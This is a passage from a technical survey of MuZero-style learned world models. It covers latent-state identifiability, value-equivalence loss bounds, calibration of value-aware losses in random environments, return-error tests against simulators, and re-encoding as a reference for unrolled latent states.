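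Credit for success is ambiguous in the same way. He et al. found that MuZero played much better with search than with its policy head alone. They point out that the gain may come from the value head as well as from the learned model.

Even a mismatch between latent states can arise without any fault in the dynamics. In a cart-and-pole simulation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept the transitions exact and corrupted only the encoder, but the unrolled states no longer matched the encoded ones.

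### Harmless tags and harmful mergers

A large latent error can be harmless. For example, the latent state could include an extra number that marks whether the state was imagined. The encoder always sets this tag to 0, g always sets it to 1, and neither g nor the heads use it. Every unrolled state then differs from its re-encoded counterpart by at least 1, or by at least 1,000 if g sets the tag to 1,000. But the tag adds nothing to the value gap and has no effect on any policy or reward.

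*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which an encoder maps the outcomes of two different actions to the same latent state, even though the observations differ. The dynamics function can then predict that latent state perfectly for both actions. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 and the other 6. The value head must give both the same value, perhaps 8, so it undervalues the better outcome by 2. The latent error and the value gap are both zero, and the whole shortfall is already present in the encoded state's value.

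### How far MuZero's design narrows the freedom

Real networks can't implement every φ, and MuZero's design rules out some of the simplest. Schrittwieser and colleagues rescale each latent state so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1. Doubling the whole latent state therefore has no effect, and a tag of 1,000 is impossible. But a tag could still fill one of the 256 channels. In Atari a channel has 36 numbers, and switching them all from 0 to 1 moves the latent state a Euclidean distance of 6. Halving the weights that produce a channel and doubling the weights applied to it also halves that channel without changing the output, as long as other channels contain the largest and smallest numbers.

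The penalty on large weights favours the version with the smallest weights, so it may discourage a useless tag. But that version need not be the one whose distances best reflect the environment.

Sevetlidis shows that restricting the networks helps only if all the remaining versions agree on the property in question. For example, if a head always gives different outputs for different representations, its predictions reveal whether a change to the input alters the representation. MuZero's heads don't generally satisfy this condition, because two positions can have the same value and policy now but different futures, and their latent states must differ to predict those futures.

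The shared heads are a more serious constraint. MuZero applies the same value head to encoded and unrolled states, and training pushes its two estimates for the same moment toward the same target. Training also pushes the rewards and policies that g and the heads predict from the two states toward shared targets. If the two latent states are close together, the value head also can't easily change its estimate for one without changing its estimate for the other.

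This constrains what the networks compute from the two states, but not the states themselves, so the harmless tag satisfies it perfectly. The constraint also applies directly only to recorded action sequences of up to five steps, whereas the search evaluates many others.

### When a latent state does have a true version

Research on identifiability studies when a learned representation must match the hidden variables that generated the data. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study the training method that LeWorldModel builds on. They assume that the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian. At each step, the variables shrink by a factor ρ, new noise is added, and an unknown function maps them to observations. Training makes successive encodings as similar as possible while keeping their distribution Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove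 that the best encoder recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection.

The proof uses the fact that nonlinear functions of the hidden variables are harder to predict than linear ones. If ρ is 0.9, a linear function has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, a purely quadratic one 0.81, and a purely cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes successive encodings less similar. Since rotations preserve distances, a distance in this latent space is a distance between hidden states, so the size of a latent error is meaningful.

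The guarantee weakens gradually if training is imperfect. For example, if ρ = 0.9 and the encodings have exactly the right covariance, the mean squared recovery error is at most 0.11 when the loss is 0.018 above the minimum. But among worlds with independent variables, an unchanging distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds actions to the model. It assumes that the hidden state changes linearly, as z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + noise, and that training compares each predicted latent state with the encoding of what followed. Under the paper's conditions, the encoder and the dynamics match the true ones up to a single shared rotation.

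One condition concerns how predictable the hidden directions are, measured by the share of each direction's variance that the current state and action explain. The smallest share must exceed the square of the largest. Shares of 0.9 and 0.85 meet this condition because 0.85 is greater than 0.81. If the condition fails, as it does with shares of 0.9 and 0.5, the encoder might represent a nonlinear function of the more predictable direction instead of the less predictable direction.

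| Assumption | What it buys | Does it hold for MuZero? |
|---|---|---|
| Observations determine the hidden state | Recovery is possible at all | Depends on the game |
| Hidden states are Gaussian and change linearly | Nonlinear distortions become less predictable | No, for example in Go |
| Encodings have a standard Gaussian distribution | No collapse and no stretching | No |
| No direction is much less predictable than the others | Every hidden direction gets represented | Unknown |
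| Actions vary even within the same state | The effect of an action separates from that of the state | Less so as training continues |
| The loss compares predicted and encoded states | The dynamics use the encoder's coordinates | No, though EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 have such a loss |

The assumption about actions is needed because, as with value equivalence, training barely constrains a model's predictions for actions the agent rarely takes. For Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues made MuZero's choice of actions greedier in stages during training, which makes those actions less varied.

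*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee. It proves that its method recovers task-relevant variables up to an affine map, which can stretch the latent space as well as rotate it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the method perfectly matches the joint distribution of neighbouring image embeddings and that past and future embeddings contain enough information about the hidden state. Even if these assumptions hold, an affine map could turn the 20% error in the earlier table into 2.5%.

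None of these guarantees covers training on rewards, values and policies alone. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) tested how much of a four-dimensional hidden state a Dreamer-style model encodes in its latent state when trained on such targets. With a single value as the target, a linear probe explained 10% of the variance in the hidden state, against 76.5% when the target covered all four dimensions. As the number of independent targets rose from one to four, the latent state encoded exactly as many dimensions as there were targets. MuZero predicts many quantities, so its targets may constrain many dimensions, but they don't constrain any that have no effect on those predictions.

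Agreement between the encoders of separately trained agents might suggest that the latent coordinates are not arbitrary, but it is not evidence that the dynamics are right. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) compared training runs on three control tasks after finding the best affine map between their latent spaces. TD-MPC2's encoders agreed much better than DreamerV3's (scores of 87.5% and 43.4%), but its states unrolled one second ahead matched the encoded states much less well than DreamerV3's did (15.5% and 52.3%).

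### Declaring a reference

A similar problem arises when researchers ask whether a network contains a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require researchers to specify in advance which simplified picture of the world they are looking for and which simple functions may extract it from the network. Without such limits, almost any network could count as containing a world model, given a complicated enough function.

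To attribute an error in MuZero, we likewise have to specify what we compare the latent state with and which networks we hold fixed. We can compare it with the real rewards and returns, the encoding of the real future observation, a property of the simulator's state that a probe reads out, an observation or encoding that an extra loss trains the latent state to match, the result of another planner using the same model, or the model's own predictions at other depths.

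## When the training loss itself favours a wrong model

MuZero's latent states have no true version to compare with, but its training loss is easy to measure. A low loss can partly substitute for that comparison if the environment is deterministic. If the environment is random, the model with the lowest possible loss may be wrong, so an agent can fail even though its networks have fitted their targets perfectly.

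### What a low loss guarantees

The 2021 bound by Grimm and colleagues on the proper value-equivalence error for the agent's current policy π has an explicit form. If ℓ is the simplified MuZero loss at one state and E[ℓ] is its average over the states that π visits, then

$$\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^{K} v_\pi\|^2 \le C\,\mathbb E[\ell],\qquad C=a(a+K+2),\qquad a=\gamma^K\,\frac{\kappa+\gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n}$$

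The left side is zero if the model is properly equivalent for π. K is the number of unrolled steps, and n is the number of real rewards in the value target.

The proof simplifies MuZero. It uses squared errors, whereas MuZero predicts distributions over values and trains them with cross-entropy. It leaves out the policy loss and treats the search's value estimate as equal to the value head's. It also assumes that the value head's largest error in any state is less than κ times its root-mean-square error over the visited states.

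Even under these conditions the bound is loose. With MuZero's Atari settings (K = 5, n = 10, γ = 0.997), C is about 4,760 if κ is 1, its lowest possible value. An average loss of 0.01 then guarantees only that the error is below about 7.

A random environment creates a worse problem, because the loss can't get close to zero. In the earlier example, A leads to B (worth 10) or C (worth 0) with equal probability. The best single prediction is 5, which is always wrong by 5, so the expected squared error can't fall below 25. One step of the proof replaces the average squared difference between prediction and target with the square of their average difference, which discards the variance of both. The inequality still holds, but with a loss of 25 it rules out almost nothing. To know whether training leads to a correct model, we have to find out which model has the lowest loss.

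### A correct model with twice the loss

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) answers this for a family of losses that includes MuZero's. Each loss unrolls the model for m steps and compares the value of the predicted state with a target made of b real rewards plus a value estimate. In MuZero, m and b are both at least 1. Setting b to 0 gives Farahmand's iterative value-aware loss, IterVAML, and setting m to 0 gives ordinary value learning without a model.

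A loss is calibrated if whatever minimises it also minimises the error we care about, as long as the agent can represent a correct solution. Voelcker and colleagues prove that the model-based losses in this family, as normally used, are uncalibrated when the model is stochastic (it samples a next state instead of computing a single one).

The reason is visible in the example. Let X be the value of one state sampled from the model and Y the value of the state that really followed. A correct stochastic model samples B half the time and C half the time, independently of what the environment does. Half the time X and Y agree, and half the time they differ by 10, so the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. A model that always predicts D, which is worth 5, has an error of 25 every time. In general,

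$$\mathbb E[(X-Y)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\mathrm{Var}(X)+\big(\mathbb E[X]-\mathbb E[Y]\big)^2$$

The correct model scores 25 + 25 + 0, and the D model scores 25 + 0 + 0. This agrees with Voelcker and colleagues' decomposition, which omits Var(Y) because the model can't affect it, leaving the value-equivalence error plus the variance of the model's predictions. The loss therefore penalises a model for being random even when the environment is random.

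This is harmless so far, because the model that always predicts D still has the right mean. The proof that the minimum can have the wrong mean assumes that no state is worth exactly the mean. Suppose D is worth 4. Always predicting D then gives a loss of 26, while the lowest loss for a model with a mean of 5 is 30 (predicting D five times in six and B otherwise). Training therefore favours a model whose expected next value is too low by 1. If B and C are the only states available, every model has a loss of 50, including one that always predicts B.

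| The model predicts | Mean value (true mean 5) | Standard loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C with equal probability | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| Always D, worth 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Always D, worth 4 | 4 | 26 | 26 |
| D (worth 4) five times in six, otherwise B | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Always B | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The last column shows the correction that Voelcker and colleagues propose. They draw at least two samples from the model for the same starting point, estimate the variance of the samples' values, and subtract what that variance adds to the loss. An agent usually can't rewind the environment to draw a second real outcome, but it can sample its own model repeatedly. Voelcker and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is calibrated for learning the model, though it still doesn't distinguish between models with the same mean.

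### The value head can go wrong with perfect dynamics

MuZero also trains its value head through the unrolled model, and this can teach the head wrong values even when the model is stochastic and perfect. Suppose the model samples B, while the environment has independently moved to B or C with equal probability. The target for the head's estimate at B is then 10 half the time and 0 half the time, so an estimate of 5 gives the lowest loss. The same holds at C, so the head learns 5 for both states, although the true values are 10 for B and 0 for C.

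MuZero's loss also includes step 0, where the head's input is the encoding of a real state and the target belongs to that same state. If these matched targets had the same weight as the mismatched ones, the head would predict 7.5 for B and 2.5 for C. Bootstrapped targets combine real rewards with a later value estimate. Longer ones often make the bias worse, because their variance grows with the horizon.

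A component swap would be misleading here. If the true dynamics replaced the learned ones, the values would still be wrong, and an engineer would reasonably blame the value head. But a new head trained with the same loss would learn the same wrong values.

Subtracting the variance only makes the average over the model's samples correct, so it doesn't solve this problem. Values of 10 and 0 have the same average as 5 and 5, so either pair would satisfy the corrected loss. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected loss with b = 0 for the model and an ordinary value-learning loss for the head.

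### Deterministic models, including MuZero's own

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so its predictions add no variance. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic latent model can give the exact expected next value even in a random environment. They assume that the state space is compact and connected, that the transitions, encoder and value function are continuous, and that the encoder maps each state to a different latent state. The proof works because a continuous value function that takes the values 0 and 10 must also take the value 5, so some latent state has the value the model needs. They therefore class MuZero's loss as calibrated for deterministic models.

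The theorem covers a single step, and it shows only that a suitable model exists. Adding a consistency loss can also move the minimum of the training loss away from that model. With a squared error, the consistency loss is lowest when the model predicts the average of the possible next encodings, but the value of that average generally differs from the average of their values. Suppose B is encoded as 1 and C as 0, and the value head computes 10z². The consistency loss is lowest at z = 0.5, where the head outputs 2.5. The value loss is lowest at about z = 0.71, where the head outputs 5. Training on the sum of the two losses leaves z between these points, so the model undervalues the action. The conflict disappears if the value is an affine function of the encoding (linear plus a constant). Dropping the consistency loss is not an option in hard tasks, because without it Voelcker and colleagues'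 agents failed completely on the humanoid.

Training on recorded actions causes another problem for deterministic models in random environments. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. An agent that hugs without looking should expect a reward of 0.25. But a competent agent hugs only teddies, so in its recorded experience "visit the forest, then hug" always earns a reward of 1. A model that receives the actions but not the type of bear therefore learns to predict 1.

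The policy that produced the data hugs half the time and runs half the time, and this model correctly gives it a value of 0.5. Grimm and colleagues' bound concerns only this policy, so it can't reveal the model's fault, which appears when a planner considers hugging every time. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, an agent that plans with the model will go into the forest instead, where the best policy earns only 0.5.

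More data of the same kind makes the model converge more precisely on the wrong answer. Random exploration helps, but slowly. If the agent picks a random action a fraction ε of the time, the predicted reward for hugging is 1 − 0.75ε, which stays above 0.6 until more than half of the actions are random.

Rezende and colleagues found that MuZero's search did surprisingly well with such a model, partly because the value estimate after the first action is still correct. But in MiniPacman, a simplified Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, they trained every model on data from the same fixed policy, and the model that received only the actions still led to visibly lower scores. They fix this by giving the model one more input, such as the action the agent intended before exploration noise changed it. In the forest example, the intended action reveals which bear the agent saw.

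Stochastic MuZero makes a similar change to the model. It first computes an afterstate, the direct result of the agent's action, and then samples a chance outcome that leads to the next state. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes how the search tree alternates between decision nodes and chance nodes, which separates the effect of an action from luck. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports that the method averaged about 510,000 points in the sliding-tile game 2048, comparable to other learning algorithms.

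That score doesn't show whether the objective is sound. Voelcker and colleagues point out that Stochastic MuZero made the model stochastic without adapting the loss, and that it trains its chance codes with a biased gradient estimate. How much the variance problem matters depends on how training unrolls the model. The prediction and the target describe the same event if the dynamics function receives a code for the outcome that occurred, but the mismatch between B and C returns if it receives an independently sampled code.

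### What the experiments found

Voelcker and colleagues first tested the losses on small random problems with 50 states, each with 10 possible successors. They fixed the policy, supplied the true rewards, and averaged over 1,000 problems. The correction brought no benefit in nearly deterministic problems, but its advantage grew as transitions became more random. In the more random problems, the corrected loss with b = 0 gave the most accurate values. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic problems, because the models started out highly random. This supports the theory that the error depends on randomness in the model, not in the environment.

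They then trained agents on three humanoid and four dog tasks in a deterministic physics simulator. The agents followed TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, and used either a deterministic latent model or one that samples from a Gaussian. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved the stochastic agents on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. With b = 0, the correction made the models more random without noticeably reducing their value error. Voelcker and colleagues suspect that most of the gain on the humanoid tasks came from better training of the value head.

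Stochastic models outperformed deterministic ones on the dog tasks, possibly because a random model's errors are harder for a value function to exploit. On the humanoid, a deterministic model with b = 0 did best.

An earlier paper from the same group is harder to interpret. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) added increasing noise to the actions of a running humanoid. All agents coped with a little noise. At the highest level, the agent with the MuZero loss did about as well as a baseline trained without any value-aware loss, while the IterVAML agent's performance dropped less. They attributed the MuZero agent's drop to the biased value learning described above. But their proof assumes a stochastic model, and they followed TD-MPC's implementation, which uses a deterministic one. The 2025 paper classifies the MuZero loss with a deterministic model as calibrated, so the theory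 no longer explains the drop.

### Separating the objective from other causes

If the training loss favours a wrong model, the error remains even with perfect optimisation. Retraining the dynamics function or the value head leads back to the same minimum, so it makes little sense to attribute the error to either. To identify the cause, one has to change the loss, the data, the network size and the optimisation separately.

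| Change, with all else fixed | What an improvement suggests | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the loss | The objective was at fault | Random problems, humanoid and dog tasks |
| Make the environment less random | The objective was at fault, or the task became easier | Random problems, humanoid with action noise |
| Use a larger model | Capacity was too low | Random problems; the 2023 paper also shrank networks on two robot tasks |
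| Add data from the same policy | Data was too scarce | Not tested separately in these papers |
| Compute the converged model exactly | Optimisation or data was at fault | The forest example |

Losses should be compared at the same noise level, as in the 2023 experiment. Noise also makes control harder, so comparing a deterministic and a noisy version of one task isn't enough to isolate the effect of the loss. The corrected and standard losses should also use the same number of model samples, because averaging k samples already divides the variance term by k.

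The data test depends on the shape of the learning curve. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) bound an agent's return error by the errors in its dynamics and rewards, and assume that both shrink towards zero as a power of the number of samples. Their analysis requires deterministic dynamics and a state space that the model shares with the environment. With an uncalibrated loss, the error can level off above zero. In the example where D is worth 4, the expected next value stays too low by 1 however many transitions the agent collects.

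The network-size test can also mislead in the other direction. If a larger model can represent a state worth exactly 5, the same uncalibrated loss gives the right mean and the error disappears. This makes insufficient capacity look like the cause, even though correcting the loss would have removed the error in the smaller model too.

Rezende and colleagues' forest example separates the causes of error most clearly. They computed the converged models directly from the known transition probabilities for 500 random policies, so neither scarce data nor poor optimisation could have caused the errors. The better the policy that supplied the data, the more the model without the extra input overestimated the reward the agent could get.

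## Checking predicted returns against the real environment

Reward is the most direct reference outside the latent space. We can choose a sequence of actions, unroll the model along it, add up the rewards it predicts, and subtract the total reward the simulator gives for the same actions. Both totals are in the game's own units, so nobody has to decide what a latent state should contain. Schrittwieser and colleagues described value equivalence this way, saying that a trajectory through the model should earn the same cumulative reward as one through the environment when both start from the same real state. Jinke He and colleagues measured how close trained MuZero agents come to this in a study released as a preprint in 2023 and presented at the ECAI conference in 2024.

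### The error of a sequence and the error of a policy

Let the agent be in a real state s, and take a sequence **a** of h actions. Write u for the simulator's rewards and r for the model's. The two returns are

$$R(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}u_{t+k},\qquad \hat R(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}r^{k}$$

and the error for the sequence is |R − R̂|. Neither sum includes an estimate of what happens after step h, so the value head plays no part.

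For a policy π, He and colleagues average the difference over the sequences that π would produce, and only then take the absolute value:

$$\left|\,\mathbb E_{\mathbf a\sim\pi}\big[R(s,\mathbf a)-\hat R(s,\mathbf a)\big]\right|$$

The policy chooses its actions in the real environment, and the model receives the actions that result. Because the average comes first, errors in opposite directions cancel, as they did for the coin-flip policy in the model with left and right swapped:

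| | True return | Predicted return | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Sequence 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| A policy that picks each half the time | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A planner that uses the model to choose between the two sequences will pick the second and lose 2, so a low policy error is weaker evidence than a low error on each sequence.

### How the error behaves

He et al. trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole upright), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. The agents for the first two games were tiny, with latent states of 8 and 10 numbers. The Breakout agents used EfficientZero's code without its additions, so they had no consistency loss. The researchers saved each agent's weights at several stages of training.

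They first tested each model on its own agent's policy, over horizons no longer than the number of steps unrolled in training (10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). In all three games, the error was close to zero over the shortest horizons and grew as the horizon lengthened. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

The error also fell near the end of training, but the models may not have improved. Each stage was tested on states from its own play, and He and colleagues suggest that the policy may simply have stabilized. In Cart Pole, for example, the reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, so if the policy never drops the pole, a model that always predicts 1 has no error, however inaccurate its dynamics are.

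The second test covered every possible action sequence, including ones the agent would hardly ever choose. The sequences had 8 steps in Cart Pole and 4 in the other games. This gives 256 sequences per state in both Cart Pole, which has two actions, and Lunar Lander, which has four. He et al. ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them, and the model's error tended to be larger on less likely sequences. This pattern held in every game and at every stage of training. It seemed to become stronger as training went on, perhaps because the agent's choices became less varied.

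No sensible player would try most of those sequences, so an inaccurate model of them might do little harm. The third test looked at policies the agent learned during training. He et al. took the model from one stage of training and used it to evaluate the same agent's policy from every other stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later, better policies. This limits planning, which is meant to improve on the current policy. If the model predicts a poor return for a good policy, a deeper search won't find that policy.

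The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the horizon was only 5 steps. When He and colleagues repeated the test over 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three games and the mismatch between stages was clearer. But 50 steps is ten times as far as the Breakout models were unrolled in training, so that result also reflects their use outside the range they were trained for.

### Planning with the learned model and with the true one

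To see whether these errors affect play, He and colleagues ran tree search with the learned model and with the simulator, removing the value head in both cases. When the search reached a new node, it took random actions and added up the rewards, looking at most 16 steps ahead in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They ran each search once guided by the policy head's probabilities and once with equal probabilities for all actions, which they call free search.

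Free search gives a cleaner comparison than guided search because it avoids the type mismatch that normally prevents a component swap in MuZero. With random rollouts and equal probabilities, the search never uses the prediction heads. It needs only rewards, which the simulator can supply without producing a latent state. Guided search needs the policy head, so the simulator's states must pass through the encoder, which brings back the ambiguity in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments.

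| Game | Free search with the learned model | Guided search with the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some extent after some training, but well below free search with the simulator | Beat the policy head alone, given enough simulations, but by much less than with the simulator |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the policy head alone, given enough simulations, but by much less than with the simulator |
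| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but never beat the policy head alone |

A policy prior normally saves time by directing the search to promising actions first, and an unguided search can catch up if it runs longer. This is roughly what happened when the search used the simulator. When it used the learned model, the gap between guided and unguided search was wider in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and more simulations seemed unlikely to close it soon.

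He and colleagues' explanation is that the prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate. Training fits the policy head to the agent's own behaviour, and the second test had shown that the model predicts returns best for that behaviour. To check this explanation, they measured the return error on the sequences the search had simulated in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the learned prior, the search stayed closer to the policy head's probabilities and the errors were smaller. They report this direct check for only one game, early in training.

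The prior can therefore hide model errors. If an engineer flattens it to encourage exploration and the score drops, the prior will look like the cause, even though the change only exposed the search to errors the model already had.

### What the gap belongs to

The policy and value heads can't cause errors in free search or in the predicted return of a fixed action sequence, because neither calculation uses them. These errors can come only from the encoder, the dynamics function and the reward prediction, which together produce every predicted reward. A change of latent coordinates doesn't affect these rewards, so return error avoids the arbitrariness of latent error. For the same reason, we can't use it to identify which of the three networks is responsible.

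Checking the first reward can't establish that the latent transitions are at fault, even though the model computes that reward directly from the encoded state, before using any unrolled one. Errors over short horizons were close to zero, so most of the error must enter later. But the encoder may have dropped something that only matters several steps on, such as the lander's sideways speed, or the reward prediction may be accurate on encoded states but not on unrolled ones.

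*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) does separate the two kinds of error, for models that have a true latent state. If each step adds a latent error of at most ε_F, the reward changes by at most L_R per unit of latent distance, and the reward model is itself off by at most ε_R, then in the simplest case (a perfect starting state, no discounting, and errors that unrolling does not amplify) the return error over H steps grows no faster than

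$$L_R\,\varepsilon_F\,H^2+\varepsilon_R\,H$$

Doubling the horizon quadruples the first term and doubles the second. However, faster-than-linear growth in MuZero's return error as the horizon increases doesn't establish that its transitions are bad. ε_F is a distance from the true latent state and ε_R is an error relative to the true reward function on latent states, but MuZero has no true latent states or true reward function on them. A reward prediction that gets worse with every unrolled step would also produce faster-than-linear growth.

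A correct total can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the simulator gives a reward of 1 at the third step and the model predicts it at the first. At a discount of 0.997, the returns differ by only 0.006. This does no harm to a planner that compares whole three-step sequences, but it could mislead one that looks only one step ahead. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found regular spikes in the reward error of a MuZero agent playing Pong, because the model predicted points at the wrong time step. Comparing rewards step by step reveals these timing errors, but accurate rewards don't guarantee accurate transitions. In *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, Vakalis (2026) found a TD-MPC2 model whose reward errors stayed small while its latent transitions went badly wrong.

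### When there is little reward to compare

Breakout gives a reward only when the ball breaks a brick. At the usual four frames per step, a horizon of 5 steps covers a third of a second, in which the ball often hits nothing. If one 5-step stretch in ten contains a single reward of 1 and the rest contain none, a model that always predicts zero has an average error of only 0.1. The agent's actions also have little time to affect the ball, so good and bad policies earn nearly the same return. He et al. suggest this is why the mismatch between stages was hard to see in Breakout.

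This check is even harder to apply to Go, because DeepMind trained no reward prediction for it, so a Go model has no meaningful predicted rewards to add up. One would have to add the value head's estimate at the end of the sequence, and the result would then include the value head's errors again.

Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, measured how much of the return error comes from a few steps. They studied Atari models that predict images, so they could replace single predicted transitions with real ones, which is impossible in MuZero. For each game, they used a fixed detector to identify rewards and endings from pairs of frames, then compared the resulting 60-step return with the emulator's. Across 44 combinations of model and data, replacing only the transitions around real rewards and endings removed a median of 70% of the return error, compared with 17% for the same number of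 random transitions. For one model playing Freeway, correcting an average of 2.8 of the 60 steps removed 69% of the error.

These errors also affected planning. When Liu and Tang had models choose among eight plans, correcting the same few transitions cut the median regret (the scaled loss from not choosing the best plan) from 0.565 to 0.141. In the deterministic models they trained themselves, most of the missed rewards were absent from the predictions altogether, rather than mistimed like the points in Pong. Counting predictions up to eight steps early or late raised the share of Freeway rewards that the model caught from 9% to only 15%.

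If MuZero's errors are concentrated in the same way, its average return error depends heavily on how many rewards fall within the horizon. A higher error in Lunar Lander than in Breakout would then be weak evidence of which model is worse. Some of the error's growth with horizon could also occur because longer sequences contain more rewards to mispredict. Reporting the error separately for sequences with and without a real reward would help distinguish these cases, and it doesn't require any information from the latent space.

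### Why a poor model might still help

He and colleagues limit their conclusions to MuZero trained with its original loss. They did not test agents with a reconstruction or consistency loss, but they expect that such agents may generalise better when data is scarce, because those losses provide more information to learn from.

In their results, planning with the model improves the policy only a little, which leaves MuZero's strong play unexplained. They conjecture that the model mainly contributes a richer representation of values and policies than a network learns from one-step methods such as deep Q-learning. On this view, g works partly as extra layers of a value and policy network, and the policy prior keeps the planning conservative.

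Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero on Ms. Pacman with a Q-learning loss and no search. It learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. They suggested that search provides better training targets than Q-learning does. But their change removed both the search targets and the multi-step predictions, so the loss of either could explain the result, and none of their experiments separates the two. A further experiment could keep the unrolled loss, which trains the multi-step predictions, and take the policy targets from somewhere other than search.

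### What later work has changed

Guei and colleagues trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and confirmed that predictions get worse as the model is unrolled further. They also found that this can matter less than it seems to, because a tree search averages many value estimates. In Go, the unrolled values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the average was more accurate than the individual estimates. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, but the errors stayed within bounds.

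Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the score fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suspect that accumulated value errors caused the fall. Their searches used the value head, so the fall can't be attributed to the encoder, dynamics and reward prediction alone, as He and colleagues' gap can. Their agents also learned to reconstruct observations, and the Atari agents had a consistency loss, so they were not quite the same kind of agent as He and colleagues'.

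*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that uniform random search can fail with high probability over long horizons even if both the model and the value function are perfect, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With four actions and ten steps, there are already about a million. The complete failure of free search in Lunar Lander and Breakout is therefore evidence of model error only to the extent that the same search does better with the simulator.

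The same paper reports that adding planning made an agent called MR.Q worse, even though its model was more accurate than that of TD-MPC2, which benefits from planning. It also reports that collecting data with a planner instead of the learned policy makes value estimates too high. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) traces a similar overestimate in TD-MPC2 to the mismatch between the planner that collects the data and the policy the agent learns, and keeps the two closer together. The planning test by He and colleagues has no value head, so it excludes this problem by design. The gap they measured may therefore be only part of what goes wrong in a complete agent.

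Swapping in the simulator also changes both which sequences the search explores and how it scores them. *pico-WAM* (2026) separates these effects for a small world model. Scoring the learned policy's plans in the simulator raised the task score by 12.2 points, while using the simulator to generate plans for the learned model to score brought no detectable gain. The first half of this test would work for MuZero too, since one can run the action sequences its search proposes in the simulator to get their real rewards.

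*VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) provides the strongest support for the idea that a prior can protect a planner from its model's errors. Hu and Xu trained a latent model on recorded data to predict only how far each imagined state is from a goal. Their planner searches over the random inputs of a policy that imitates the data, so the plans it considers stay close to the model's training data. On 17 datasets without images, the average success rate was 63.2%, against 32.9% for the strongest comparable model-free method. The model's latent error was orders of magnitude larger than that of a version trained to predict the next latent state, yet reducing this error lowered the success rate.

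This is more encouraging about value-trained models than He and colleagues' results, but the training differs. Hu and Xu calculate each value target exactly, from the number of recorded steps to the goal. In Atari, MuZero's value targets include estimates from its own search, so an error in the model can affect the targets that are supposed to correct it.

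## Encoding the real future as a reference for the imagined one

Return error combines the errors of the encoder, the dynamics function and the reward prediction, so we can't use it to separate them. To examine the dynamics function more closely, we need latent states to compare its outputs with. We get these by running the imagined actions in the simulator and encoding the resulting observations, then use them as a reference for the unrolled latent states. This procedure, re-encoding, is the closest thing MuZero has to a true dynamics function, but any errors in the encoder carry over to the reference.

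### The procedure and its two uses

Suppose the agent is at time t and its search has considered the actions a¹ to aᵏ. Re-encoding then takes five steps:

1. Save a snapshot of the simulator.
2. Encode the history so far, z⁰ = h(o₁,…,o_t), and unroll g along the actions to get zᵏ.
3. Run the same actions in the simulator and record the new observations.
4. Encode the longer history to get eᵏ = h(o₁,…,o_{t+k}).
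5. Restore the snapshot, so that other action sequences can start from the same state.

Step 4 has to give the encoder the same kind of input it had in training. DeepMind's Atari agent encodes 32 frames, so after three actions the input should contain the 3 new frames and the 29 frames just before them.

The first use is measurement. We can compare the two latent states directly, or compare the values that the value head reads from them:

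$$\text{latent error}=\|z^k-e^k\|,\qquad \text{value gap}=|f_v(z^k)-f_v(e^k)|$$

Only the value gap stays the same when the latent coordinates change. A variant applies g once to the re-encoded state eᵏ⁻¹ and compares the result with eᵏ. This measures the error added by one application of g, excluding errors carried over from earlier steps.

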